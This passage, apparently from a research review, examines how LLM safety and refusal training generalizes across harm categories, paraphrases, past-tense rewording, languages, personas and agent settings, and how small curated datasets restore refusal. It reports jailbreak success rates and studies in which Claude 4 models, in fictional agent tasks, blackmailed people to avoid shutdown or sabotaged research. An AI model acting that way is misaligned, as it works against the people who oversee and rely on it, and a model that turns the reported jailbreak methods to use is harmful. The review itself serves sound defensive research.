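A few hundred examples were therefore enough to teach the model to refuse harmful requests in the missing wording, including requests it hadn't trained on. But the same 394 examples left attack success at 24% in one mixture and reduced it to zero in another, so their number alone doesn't explain the result. Their share of the data mattered, and a higher share also caused more over-refusal. The harmless requests in the test covered the same topics as the harmful ones, which made them easy to refuse by mistake. WildJailbreak's ablation suggests that adding harmless questions about the past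 that resemble the harmful ones might reduce over-refusal, but this experiment didn't try that.

No published study seems to have tested past-tense rewording on the newest text models. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports that it still works on some recent models that handle images, though its effect varies with the kind of harm. For text, the closest recent evidence comes from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested persuasive rewording in single attempts with no feedback from the target model. These attempts succeeded 3.00% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

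Those rates are far below the 57% for one past-tense attempt on GPT-4o, but the attack was different and the judging was stricter, since four of five judges had to agree. A low success rate per attempt also doesn't necessarily make a model safe from an attacker who tries many rewordings. If every attempt had an independent chance p of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^20, which is about 46% for p = 3%. The true figure would be lower because real attempts aren't independent: some requests are much easier to get answered than others.

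The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 also shows that resistance to rewording doesn't improve with every release. Models can still differ widely on other formats. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) turned harmful Chinese-language requests into multiple-choice questions. On one dataset, attack success ranged from 1% to 12% across the test conditions for GPT-5, and from 8% to 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.

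Ordinary paraphrases weaken refusal much less. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) replaced the harmful words in each request with blanks, had a language model paraphrase the remaining sentence, and filled the blanks with various harmful items. Paraphrasing plain requests didn't make attacks more successful overall, but paraphrasing requests that were already disguised raised the attack success rate on all seven models tested, by at most 3.7 points.

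Whether a model refused could depend more on the item filling the blank in a sentence than on the rest of the sentence. Sentences that drew unsafe answers with some items but not others produced at least 60% of the unsafe answers, and testing each sentence with only one item would have missed about half of the vulnerable sentences. A model can thus refuse a request about one item and answer an almost identical request about another, and counting broad harm categories wouldn't detect this difference.

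### Languages

Language was one of the first known gaps in safety training. According to Neuwinger and colleagues, Deng and colleagues and others found in 2023 and 2024 that models often answered harmful requests in translation after refusing them in English, especially in languages with little training text. Deng and colleagues also generated multilingual safety data to reduce the problem. Aakanksha and colleagues (2024) collected attack prompts written by people in eight languages. They distinguished harms recognized worldwide from local ones and trained models with different proportions of safety examples.

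The safety gap between English and other languages no longer runs in the same direction for every model. Neuwinger and colleagues translated HarmBench requests into 59 languages and tested several open models. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers to the original English requests, but it answered an average of 13.7% harmfully across the translations. Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers less often in translation (5.3%) than in English (13.0%), and Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% in both. Testing only in English can therefore overstate or understate a model's safety in other languages.

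Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested transfer more directly. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had stopped from refusing by finding and removing a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. Krasnodębska and colleagues then used DPO to teach the 8-billion-parameter version to refuse again. Each training run used 2,889 preference pairs in a single language, and all the training sets covered the same harms and attack styles. The table gives attack success rates for six of the languages, with averages calculated from the published results.

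| Training language | Tested in the same language | Average over the other 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| French | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% |

Before training, attacks succeeded 59% of the time on average. Refusal carried over well from every training language, but with the same number of pairs, it carried over much better from English than from Latvian. Related languages, such as Polish and Czech, gave similar results. A model's knowledge of the training language seems to matter a great deal, although differences in the quality of the generated examples could also contribute.

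These models could once refuse in many languages, so the training may have restored an old ability instead of creating a new one. If so, transfer might look stronger than it would in a model with no earlier safety training. The experiment also can't show how many languages a training set needs, since each set had only one.

Krasnodębska and colleagues did vary the number of languages in another experiment, but the number of pairs changed too. They call six of the languages high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). But all six low-resource languages have far more text available than many African or Asian languages do.

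| Training set | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

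On the larger model, training in English alone left a gap, with attacks in Slovenian succeeding 20% of the time. Training in all twelve languages almost eliminated that gap. On the smaller 8B model, the twelve-language set did worse than English alone in the low-resource languages, even though it had twelve times as many pairs. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English isn't enough, but their results on the smaller model don't support this.

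One possible explanation is that the smaller model switched to English. After English-only training, it replied to German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian prompts in the correct language nearly 40% less often, whereas the larger model almost always used the prompt's language. gpt-oss-20b, the safest of the other open models tested, also responded to nearly every harmful request by refusing in English. A model that switches to English may be safe without having learned to refuse in the user's language, but its refusals will be less useful to people who can't read English.

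In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a guard classifier on between two and twelve languages and tested each version on 17. The scores are F1 on harmful prompts, multiplied by 100, from their own test and an outside one, PolyGuardPrompts.

| Training languages | Own test | PolyGuardPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| 4 | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| 6 | 84.8 | 78.7 |
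| 9 | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| 12 | 85.3 | 79.0 |

Adding Arabic and Japanese to the smallest training set, which contained English and Hindi, raised the guard's average across the 17 languages in its own test by 5.2 points. If only Arabic and Japanese had improved, they would have had to gain about 44 points each, so other languages almost certainly improved too. Increasing the number of training languages from four to twelve added only one more point.

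Joshi and colleagues built their dataset by translating English examples, with about 43,000 per language in the full version, so the number of examples probably grew with the number of languages. The first improvement could therefore come from more data as well as more languages. The later plateau is easier to interpret, since neither extra languages nor extra translations helped much. These results may not apply to chat models, which have to produce a safe answer in each language, while a guard only has to label prompts and answers.

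Neuwinger and colleagues tested whether chat models' refusals transfer to new languages. From 2,000 English requests, they generated training prompts in 44 languages, along with harmless prompts of the same form. After SFT and DPO, average attack success on the multilingual HarmBench fell from 15.9% to 2.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.5% to 2.9% for Olmo-3-7B. It fell nearly as much in languages absent from training as in those included. Over-refusal on Olmo rose from 2.7% to 19.8% of harmless prompts. Some of these refusals may have been justified, since human raters agreed that only 65% of the supposedly harmless prompts they checked were harmless.

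The experiment didn't include a model trained only on the English examples, so it doesn't show how many of the 44 languages were necessary. To isolate the effect of variety, an experimenter could compare a model trained on Krasnodębska and colleagues' 2,889 pairs, spread evenly over twelve languages (about 240 in each), with one trained on 2,889 pairs in English. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison.

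Refusal transfers less well to some languages, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, identifies the amount of a language in pretraining as the main bottleneck. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly linked to the internal patterns that models use to represent harm in English. This may help explain the weaker transfer, but the evidence is correlational, and the review also describes work that found a shared pattern of refusal across languages. The two findings could both be right if models share that pattern mainly between languages they handle well. More safety examples in a language that models handle poorly would then help less than they would in one that models handle well.

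Translation also leaves out harms specific to a place. When Neuwinger and colleagues replaced general items in their prompts with local groups, events or institutions, attacks on most models succeeded slightly less often overall. But with the wording held fixed, fewer than half of the requests that jailbroke a model did so in both the local and general versions. *SEA-Guard* gives some evidence of transfer from local harms to general ones. Its guards were trained only on culturally specific examples from Southeast Asia but remained competitive with other guards on general safety tests.

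### User personas and model personas

"Persona" can mean either the person asking or the character the model is told to play. These need separate tests, because a model might refuse a request from anyone while using its own name but answer it when given another identity, or the reverse.

TRIDENT varied the person asking by generating personas, and *SEA-Guard* varied the imagined user's country, age and sex. Neither project tested whether this makes models safer than training on similar prompts from a single kind of user. Andriushchenko and Flammarion mention evidence that refusals can vary with the user's demographic group, which suggests that the question matters, but this evidence doesn't measure the effect of training on more groups.

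Researchers could directly test whether training on varied personas helps a model refuse harmful requests from new ones. They would write the same requests in two versions, one in a neutral voice and the other in many voices, train a model on each version, and test both models on voices missing from both training sets. They would also need to test harmless requests from the same personas. A pharmacist and an anonymous teenager may deserve different answers to the same question about medicine, so a model that treated every user identically wouldn't necessarily be better.

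The best evidence about the model's own persona concerns misconduct by an AI agent, not jailbreaks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could sabotage cancer research. They changed the AI's name and kept the scenario otherwise similar. The model misbehaved significantly more often under other names than as Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

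Kutasov and colleagues suggest this happened because safety training had become tied to the Claude character. Under another name, the model might act on what it learned about AI systems in pretraining, including from science fiction. They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. This significantly reduced misconduct in the tests, even though the stories weren't specifically about that misconduct. The result supports their explanation, but misconduct could fall overall without the difference between names shrinking.

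Role-play attacks also give a model another identity, but their purpose is to get forbidden content. In TRIDENT's ablation, training only on past-tense requests gave no protection against persona modulation. So neither kind of evidence shows that refusal learned under one identity reliably protects a model under others, and nobody has established how many identities a training set would need.

### From chat to agent tasks

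Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. This had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat. But when Claude 4 models acted as agents in fictional tasks, where they could use software tools and take several actions towards a goal, they sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. After testing other explanations, the researchers attributed most of the problem to gaps in safety training.

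Their most relevant experiment changed the setting but kept the users' requests the same. They used RL to train a version of Claude Sonnet 4's base model that had already had some fine-tuning. The original training prompts covered a wide range of topics, but most were harmful requests or jailbreak attempts with a short system prompt (the developer's background instructions to the model) or none at all. The researchers added more varied and complex system prompts to some of them, along with definitions of tools the model could call. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation, so the new prompts looked more like agent tasks but still weren't.

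With the augmented prompts, the model improved slightly but significantly faster on unfamiliar agent tests, which measured blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They tested whether an agent commits misconduct of its own when given an opportunity, not whether it gives in to a jailbreak. The result is therefore evidence that varied settings help safety training carry over, but only indirect evidence about jailbreak robustness.

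The researchers kept the user prompts fixed, so new subjects or wordings in those prompts can't explain the improvement. They also compared the models at the same training step, which rules out the number of updates. But they added tools and system prompts together, so the experiment can't show which helped. Some of the new system prompts also described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. These prompts would have made the decision harder as well as the setting more varied, and either change could have helped. TRIDENT's style ablation has the same ambiguity.

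Anthropic took a narrower approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5, training it on artificial scenarios similar to its agent tests. The model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in situations far from that training much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scenarios, but it does show that a near-perfect score on one kind of agent task is weak evidence about others. Kutasov and colleagues also improved agent behavior by training on chats in which users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas, so chat examples can carry over to agent tasks when their answers teach the right lesson.

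There is some evidence that protection carries over to other new settings. *SEA-Guard* trained its guard models only on text, and they improved on their starting models in six of seven cases on tests that combined text with images. The starting models could already interpret images, so only the judgment of harm had to transfer. Protection also carried over partly to long conversations in Zheng and colleagues' tests with X-Teaming. A comparable test for tool use would train one model on chats and another on the same requests inside agent tasks, then try to jailbreak both in a kind of agent task that neither had seen.

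### Where the gaps are largest

| What training lacked | How well safety carried over | Examples that closed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Strongly for plain requests, in one method | None needed beyond 80 from four other categories |
| Ordinary paraphrases | Strongly | Little gap to close |
| Past tense | Weakly in 2024 models | 394, with more over-refusal |
| Well-resourced languages | Strongly | Little gap to close |
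| Less-resourced languages | Unevenly, depending on the model | About 2,900 per language on a 70B model |
| Kinds of user | Untested | Unknown |
| Names and roles for the model | Weakly for an agent's own misconduct | Unknown |
| Agent tasks | Partly for an agent's own misconduct, untested for jailbreaks | Unknown |

Refusal carries over best when the harm is still easy to recognize. After safety training on cybercrime, a model can recognize the harm in a plain request about animal abuse, and a French translation keeps the meaning in a language the model handles well. Transfer is weaker when the new kind of prompt hides familiar signs of harm, as softer wording does, or when the model handles the language poorly. This would also explain why a few hundred examples were enough for the past tense, since the model could already interpret the questions and only had to learn that the tense didn't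 make them harmless. The account fits the results, but no one has tested it by measuring how well a model recognizes harm in each kind of prompt before training and comparing that with how far refusal carries over.

Treating the rows as independent would also be risky. When Neuwinger and colleagues put their localized requests inside standard jailbreak prompts, attacks on the Apertus and Llama models became more successful on average, while Olmo and Qwen showed no clear increase. For some models, then, good results in a new language and against a familiar attack style don't guarantee a good result when the two are combined. Tests that hold out only one kind of coverage at a time can't detect these failures.

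## Why are a thousand chosen examples sometimes enough?

Some safety datasets of 1,000 examples or fewer protect a model about as well as sets dozens of times larger. People often credit the variety of the examples, as they did with *LIMA*, but the small set could also have better answers or focus on prompts that the model gets wrong, or the model could already refuse and have needed little more training. If the quality of the answers matters most, a developer should spend money on rewriting them, whereas if the starting model matters most, 1,000 examples that work on one model may fail on another.

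### How STAR-1 got down to 1,000

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a safety training set for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources, then removed near-duplicates by comparing word sequences, vocabulary and embeddings, which left 40,961 requests, under 8% of the total. For each request, DeepSeek-R1, prompted with the safety policy for that kind of harm, wrote reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o scored each result from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three.

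The final step balanced the set across eight harm categories and the 18 sources. Each example x received the score

$$P(x) = \frac{N_{s(x)}}{N}\cdot\frac{N_{c(x)}}{N}$$

where N is the number of examples left, N_s(x) is the number from the same source and N_c(x) is the number in the same category. If either share was below average, the score was zero. An example from a source with 30% of the set and a category with 20% would score 0.06. Wang and colleagues kept removing the highest-scoring example until 1,000 remained.

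Training on these examples took only 40 updates. Across five models and four tests, the average share of safe answers rose from 54% to 94%. The training also made the models refuse harmless requests too often. Wang and colleagues reduced this over-refusal by adding up to 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On two models, this raised the score for answering harmless XSTest prompts from 69% to 78% but lowered the share of safe answers from 94% to 90%.

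To find out what made the set effective, they trained two of the models on other data. One set was a different 1,000 examples from the same 40,961, with an average score of 7.7. The others came from SafeChain, an earlier dataset whose answers include reasoning but don't cite safety policies. The table shows the share of safe answers, first averaged over the four tests and then on WildJailbreak alone.

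| Training data | Average, 1.5B model | Average, 7B model | WildJailbreak, 1.5B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 at random | 66.1% | 67.1% | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% | 72.0% | 69.2% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 medium-scoring | 76.0% | 83.9% | 70.4% | 74.0% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 high-scoring | 90.3% | 93.3% | 84.8% | 87.6% |

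Using forty times as much SafeChain data added only 4 to 5 points, whereas the high-scoring STAR-1 set beat the medium-scoring set of the same size by 14 and 9 points. Wang and colleagues credit the strict score filter and the reasoning about specific policies. They credit the policy reasoning because even the medium-scoring set beat 1,000 SafeChain examples, by 13 points on average. Almost all of that lead came from the two tests of plain harmful requests. On WildChat and WildJailbreak, which have longer and more varied prompts, both sets averaged about 75%.

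Diversity was one of their design principles, but they never varied it alone. They describe the medium-scoring set only by its scores, while the high-scoring set was also balanced, so balance could explain some of the gap between the two sets. The sets also contain different prompts, and the requests that DeepSeek-R1 handled perfectly may be clearer cases of harm. A clean test would compare the balanced 1,000 with 1,000 random examples from the 2,368 top scorers, or with as many as possible from a single category.

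### The same prompts with different answers

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the prompts fixed. They removed the reasoning from the 1,000 examples, leaving only the final answers, and trained both reasoning models and ordinary chat models on each version.

| Model | Before | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 54.1% | 90.3% |
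| Reasoning, Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 79.2% | 93.3% |
| Reasoning, Llama 8B | 55.7% | 89.5% | 94.6% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 81.6% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Chat, Qwen 7B | 80.7% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Chat, Llama 8B | 85.0% | 97.7% | 91.4% |

The smallest reasoning model gave 54% safe answers after training on plain answers and 90% after training on longer answers with reasoning. The prompts were identical, so no measure of prompt diversity could reflect that difference. The chat models, which already had safety training, did slightly or clearly better with plain answers, perhaps because the unfamiliar reasoning disturbed what they had learned. The quality of a training answer therefore seems to depend partly on the model.

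Kutasov and colleagues studied answer quality more thoroughly, again using tests of agent misconduct, not jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests on average. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of scenarios much like the tests, keeping only those in which the AI behaved well, but this reduced misconduct only to 15%.

They then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario with an extra instruction, for example to be transparent and respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI behaved well in both sets, but in the new one it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on the answers generated with the best instruction reduced misconduct to about 3%. They repeated some of the measurements with every set cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain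 the improvement.

Enlarging this better set to about 85 million tokens reduced misconduct to about 1%. Training on three million tokens of chats in which users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas achieved the same rate, even though the tests put the AI itself in the dilemma. In a broader assessment of misbehavior, the model trained on advice also did better than those trained on test-like scenarios.

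The advice data's ablations complicate this apparent win for a new kind of example over more of the old kind. To make the data, Claude drafted a user's request, revised it, wrote an answer and then rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error, when the requests weren't revised, but 19%, nearly as high as before training, when the answers weren't rewritten. The requests still covered the same range of dilemmas when the answers weren't rewritten, so their variety can't have been enough by itself. It may still have been necessary, because Kutasov and colleagues didn't try rewritten answers to a narrow set of requests.

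### Did anyone need to choose the examples?

Cao and colleagues drew random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples from ReSA's 80,426, which have summary-and-check answers, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each subset. Training on 500 examples gave protection comparable to training on the full set, and better than training on larger datasets with ordinary answers.

A random sample of 500 examples is small but still varied. On average it would include about 94 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, 25 made with PAP and 21 made with PAIR. It would have only about two harmful prompts from GPTFuzzer, the rarest source. GPTFuzzer would therefore be the best test of whether thin coverage hurts a small set, but the sweep didn't include it. The sweep used plain requests, PAP, DeepInception, and PAIR prompts written against another model. All but DeepInception were plain requests or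 styles well represented even in the small set.

Training also differed, with 15 passes and smaller batches for the small subsets and two passes for the full set. Repeated passes accounted for much of the effect in the 500-example guard test. The sweep therefore shows that ReSA contains far more examples than this model needed, but it can't show whether the 500 worked because they were varied, because they taught a useful format, or because the model was trained on them 15 times.

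Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, chose their examples by a kind of difficulty. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations h at one token and estimates the probability that it will refuse:

$$P(\text{refuse}\mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

Here σ is again the logistic function, and w and b are learned from examples of refusals and ordinary answers. In several poorly protected reasoning models, this probability rose and stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. The models therefore appeared to detect the harm but answer anyway.

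Yin and colleagues measured the drop as the highest refusal score during the reasoning minus the score at the end. They kept the 700 examples with the largest drops from 40,000 WildJailbreak training examples. The attack success figures in the table are averages over two models and two tests.

| Selection | Examples | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 0 | 30.1% |
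| Largest drop in refusal | 700 | 5.0% |
| Chosen with Llama Guard | 5,616 | 3.5% |
| Chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 2.8% |
| Everything | 40,000 | 1.6% |

The 700 examples achieved 88% of the full set's improvement with less than 2% of its data. Yin and colleagues call the results comparable, but attackers still succeeded about three times as often as they did against the model trained on the full set. The larger sets did steadily better, so quantity may also matter to some extent.

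Diversity played no part in the selection rule, so this result doesn't support the idea that a small set has to be balanced. It isn't firm evidence for choosing difficult examples either, because the comparison didn't include a random set of 700. Given ReSA's results, it wouldn't be surprising if a random set had done nearly as well.

### A model that already knew how to refuse

Yin and colleagues also reduced attack success without any safety examples. They traced the drop in refusal to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. Since this involved no further training, the model must already have had the ability to refuse.

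Two of the models they studied, the Qwen 7B and Llama 8B versions of DeepSeek-R1, are also among the five that Wang and colleagues trained on STAR-1. STAR-1 may therefore have succeeded partly by removing a late obstacle to refusal, which could plausibly take fewer examples than teaching a model about eight kinds of harm. ReSA's starting model had an even clearer head start. Before Cao and colleagues trained it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to only 3% of plain requests, as measured by the HarmBench classifier.

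Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the smallest possible set, a single example, in *Safety at One Shot*. They first fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, which removed most of their refusals. They then trained each model for ten passes on one general request for help getting around security, paired with a short refusal. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to plain requests.

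| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one safe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

One example covers one harm, one wording and one language, so the coverage it adds can't explain a recovery across all the harms in the test. Each model returned to slightly below its own original rate, and Mistral, the least safe at the start, was still the least safe. If the example had taught refusal from scratch, there would be no obvious reason for the three models to finish in the same order as they started. The results make more sense if harmful fine-tuning had suppressed the earlier safety training without erasing it, and the example restored it.

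The repair didn't make the models refuse everything. In other runs, Zhang and colleagues mixed the harmful examples with ordinary tasks, such as writing database queries, and the repair barely changed performance on those tasks. They also repaired GPT-4.1, but used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least that many.

The subject of the example made some difference. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful fine-tuning had raised the rate to 95%. A single example about illegal activity reduced it to 0.6%, one about malware to 16.4%, and one about tailored financial advice to 15.2%. Three general refusals reduced it to between 0% and 0.3%. Even the malware example, the least effective, undid most of the damage, including damage in unrelated categories.

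Zhang and colleagues explain this through gradients, the directions in which training pushes a model's parameters. They compared the gradient from one example with the average over their pool of 256 safety examples, using

$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U^{\top}\bar{U}\rVert_F^2}{\min(\text{rank}\,U,\ \text{rank}\,\bar{U})}$$

where the columns of U are the main directions of the single example's gradient and those of Ū are the main directions of the average. The measure is 1 if the smaller set of directions lies entirely within the larger, and 0 if the two have nothing in common. For general refusals it ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across four models. Safety examples about different harms therefore push the model in much the same direction, so the second and the two-hundredth add little to the first. Part of the overlap may come from the answers, since Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote all the refusals in the main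 pool and refusals tend to sound alike.

Zhang and colleagues chose the example by searching the pool for the one that would best restore the original model's responses to harmful prompts while preserving what the model had since learned about its new task. They tested with plain requests, so the result concerns restoring ordinary refusals and provides little evidence about jailbreaks that the original model would have failed to resist.

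If the repair depends on earlier training, the same example should do far less for a model without that training. The closest available evidence comes from *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025). They started with the pretrained Llama 2 models and added refusals to 52,000 general conversations. They used the same harmful requests as Zhang and colleagues, but a different judge.

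| Safety examples added | Harmful answers, 7B | Harmful answers, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 71.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 21.7% | 28.7% |
| 5,000 at random | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 9.0% |

Here 1,000 examples were not enough. The safety examples were diluted with general data, which Zhang and colleagues didn't use in the repair, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The difference is still large, since restoring refusal took one example, while building it took several thousand. A small set's success on a safety-trained model is weak evidence that a developer could build refusal from scratch with so few examples.

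### Choosing examples that last

Hsiung and colleagues mainly studied how well safety training survives later fine-tuning on other data. They embedded each safety example and measured its average similarity to the examples in a later dataset. They then safety-trained models on the most similar examples, the least similar, or a random selection, and fine-tuned each model on the later dataset. The table gives harmful answers from the 7B model after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and SAMSum, a set of conversations with summaries.

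| Safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Models trained on safety sets of equal size looked similarly safe at first, but differed after fine-tuning. Across both models, both set sizes and four fine-tuning datasets, models trained on the least similar set ended up safer than those trained on the most similar one in 15 of 16 comparisons, by about 5 points on average. The exception was the 7B model with 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuned on openly harmful answers. The effect was larger on the 13B model, but there the least similar sets also gave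 safer models before fine-tuning, so durability doesn't explain all of the difference.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when safety examples are close to the later task, the model learns safety from a narrow range of data, and later training easily overwrites it. But they measured how far the safety examples were from the later data, not how varied the examples were. A set could be far from Alpaca and still be very uniform. The result shows that the choice of examples matters when their number is fixed, but it doesn't show that variety makes a choice good. It is also hard to use, since a developer who releases a model's weights can't know what others will train it on.

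On the 7B model, the number of examples had a larger effect than similarity. Going from 1,000 random examples to 5,000 lowered the final rate by 15 points after Alpaca and 12 after SAMSum. On the 13B model, the same increase lowered it by only 6 and 4 points, but using all 7,774 examples lowered it by a further 15 and 23. These results are a reason to be cautious about very small sets. The main STAR-1 and ReSA results come from models tested straight after safety training, when this kind of weakness wouldn't show.

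### Diversity, quality or neither

| Result | What it favors | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| STAR-1, high against medium scores | Answer quality | Balance and prompts may also differ |
| STAR-1, with and without reasoning | Answers that suit the model | Reasoning also adds more text to learn from |
| Claude, better-reasoned and rewritten answers | Answer quality | Measures misconduct, not jailbreaks |
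| Claude, advice against test-like scenarios | Cannot separate a new kind of example from better answers | No narrow advice set |
| ReSA, 500 examples | Cannot tell | Varied subset, new format and more passes |
| 700 examples with the largest drop in refusal | Difficulty or an existing ability to refuse | No random set of 700 |
| One safe example | An existing ability to refuse | No test on a model without safety training |
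| Similarity to later data | Choice of examples, and also their number | Spread of the examples not measured |

Answer quality is the best-supported explanation, because two of these experiments changed the answers but kept the prompts essentially the same. None of the results isolates the effect of diversity. The closest evidence for it is still Cao and colleagues' mixture of attack sources and Kutasov and colleagues' varied settings, but both also changed something else.

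The small sets that succeeded on models' broader behavior already had a good deal of variety. STAR-1 drew on 18 sources, ReSA's random 500 examples came from four, and the advice data covered Anthropic's constitution section by section. Nobody in these experiments trained a model on 1,000 excellent answers to the same kind of request, so the results don't show that a developer can ignore variety.
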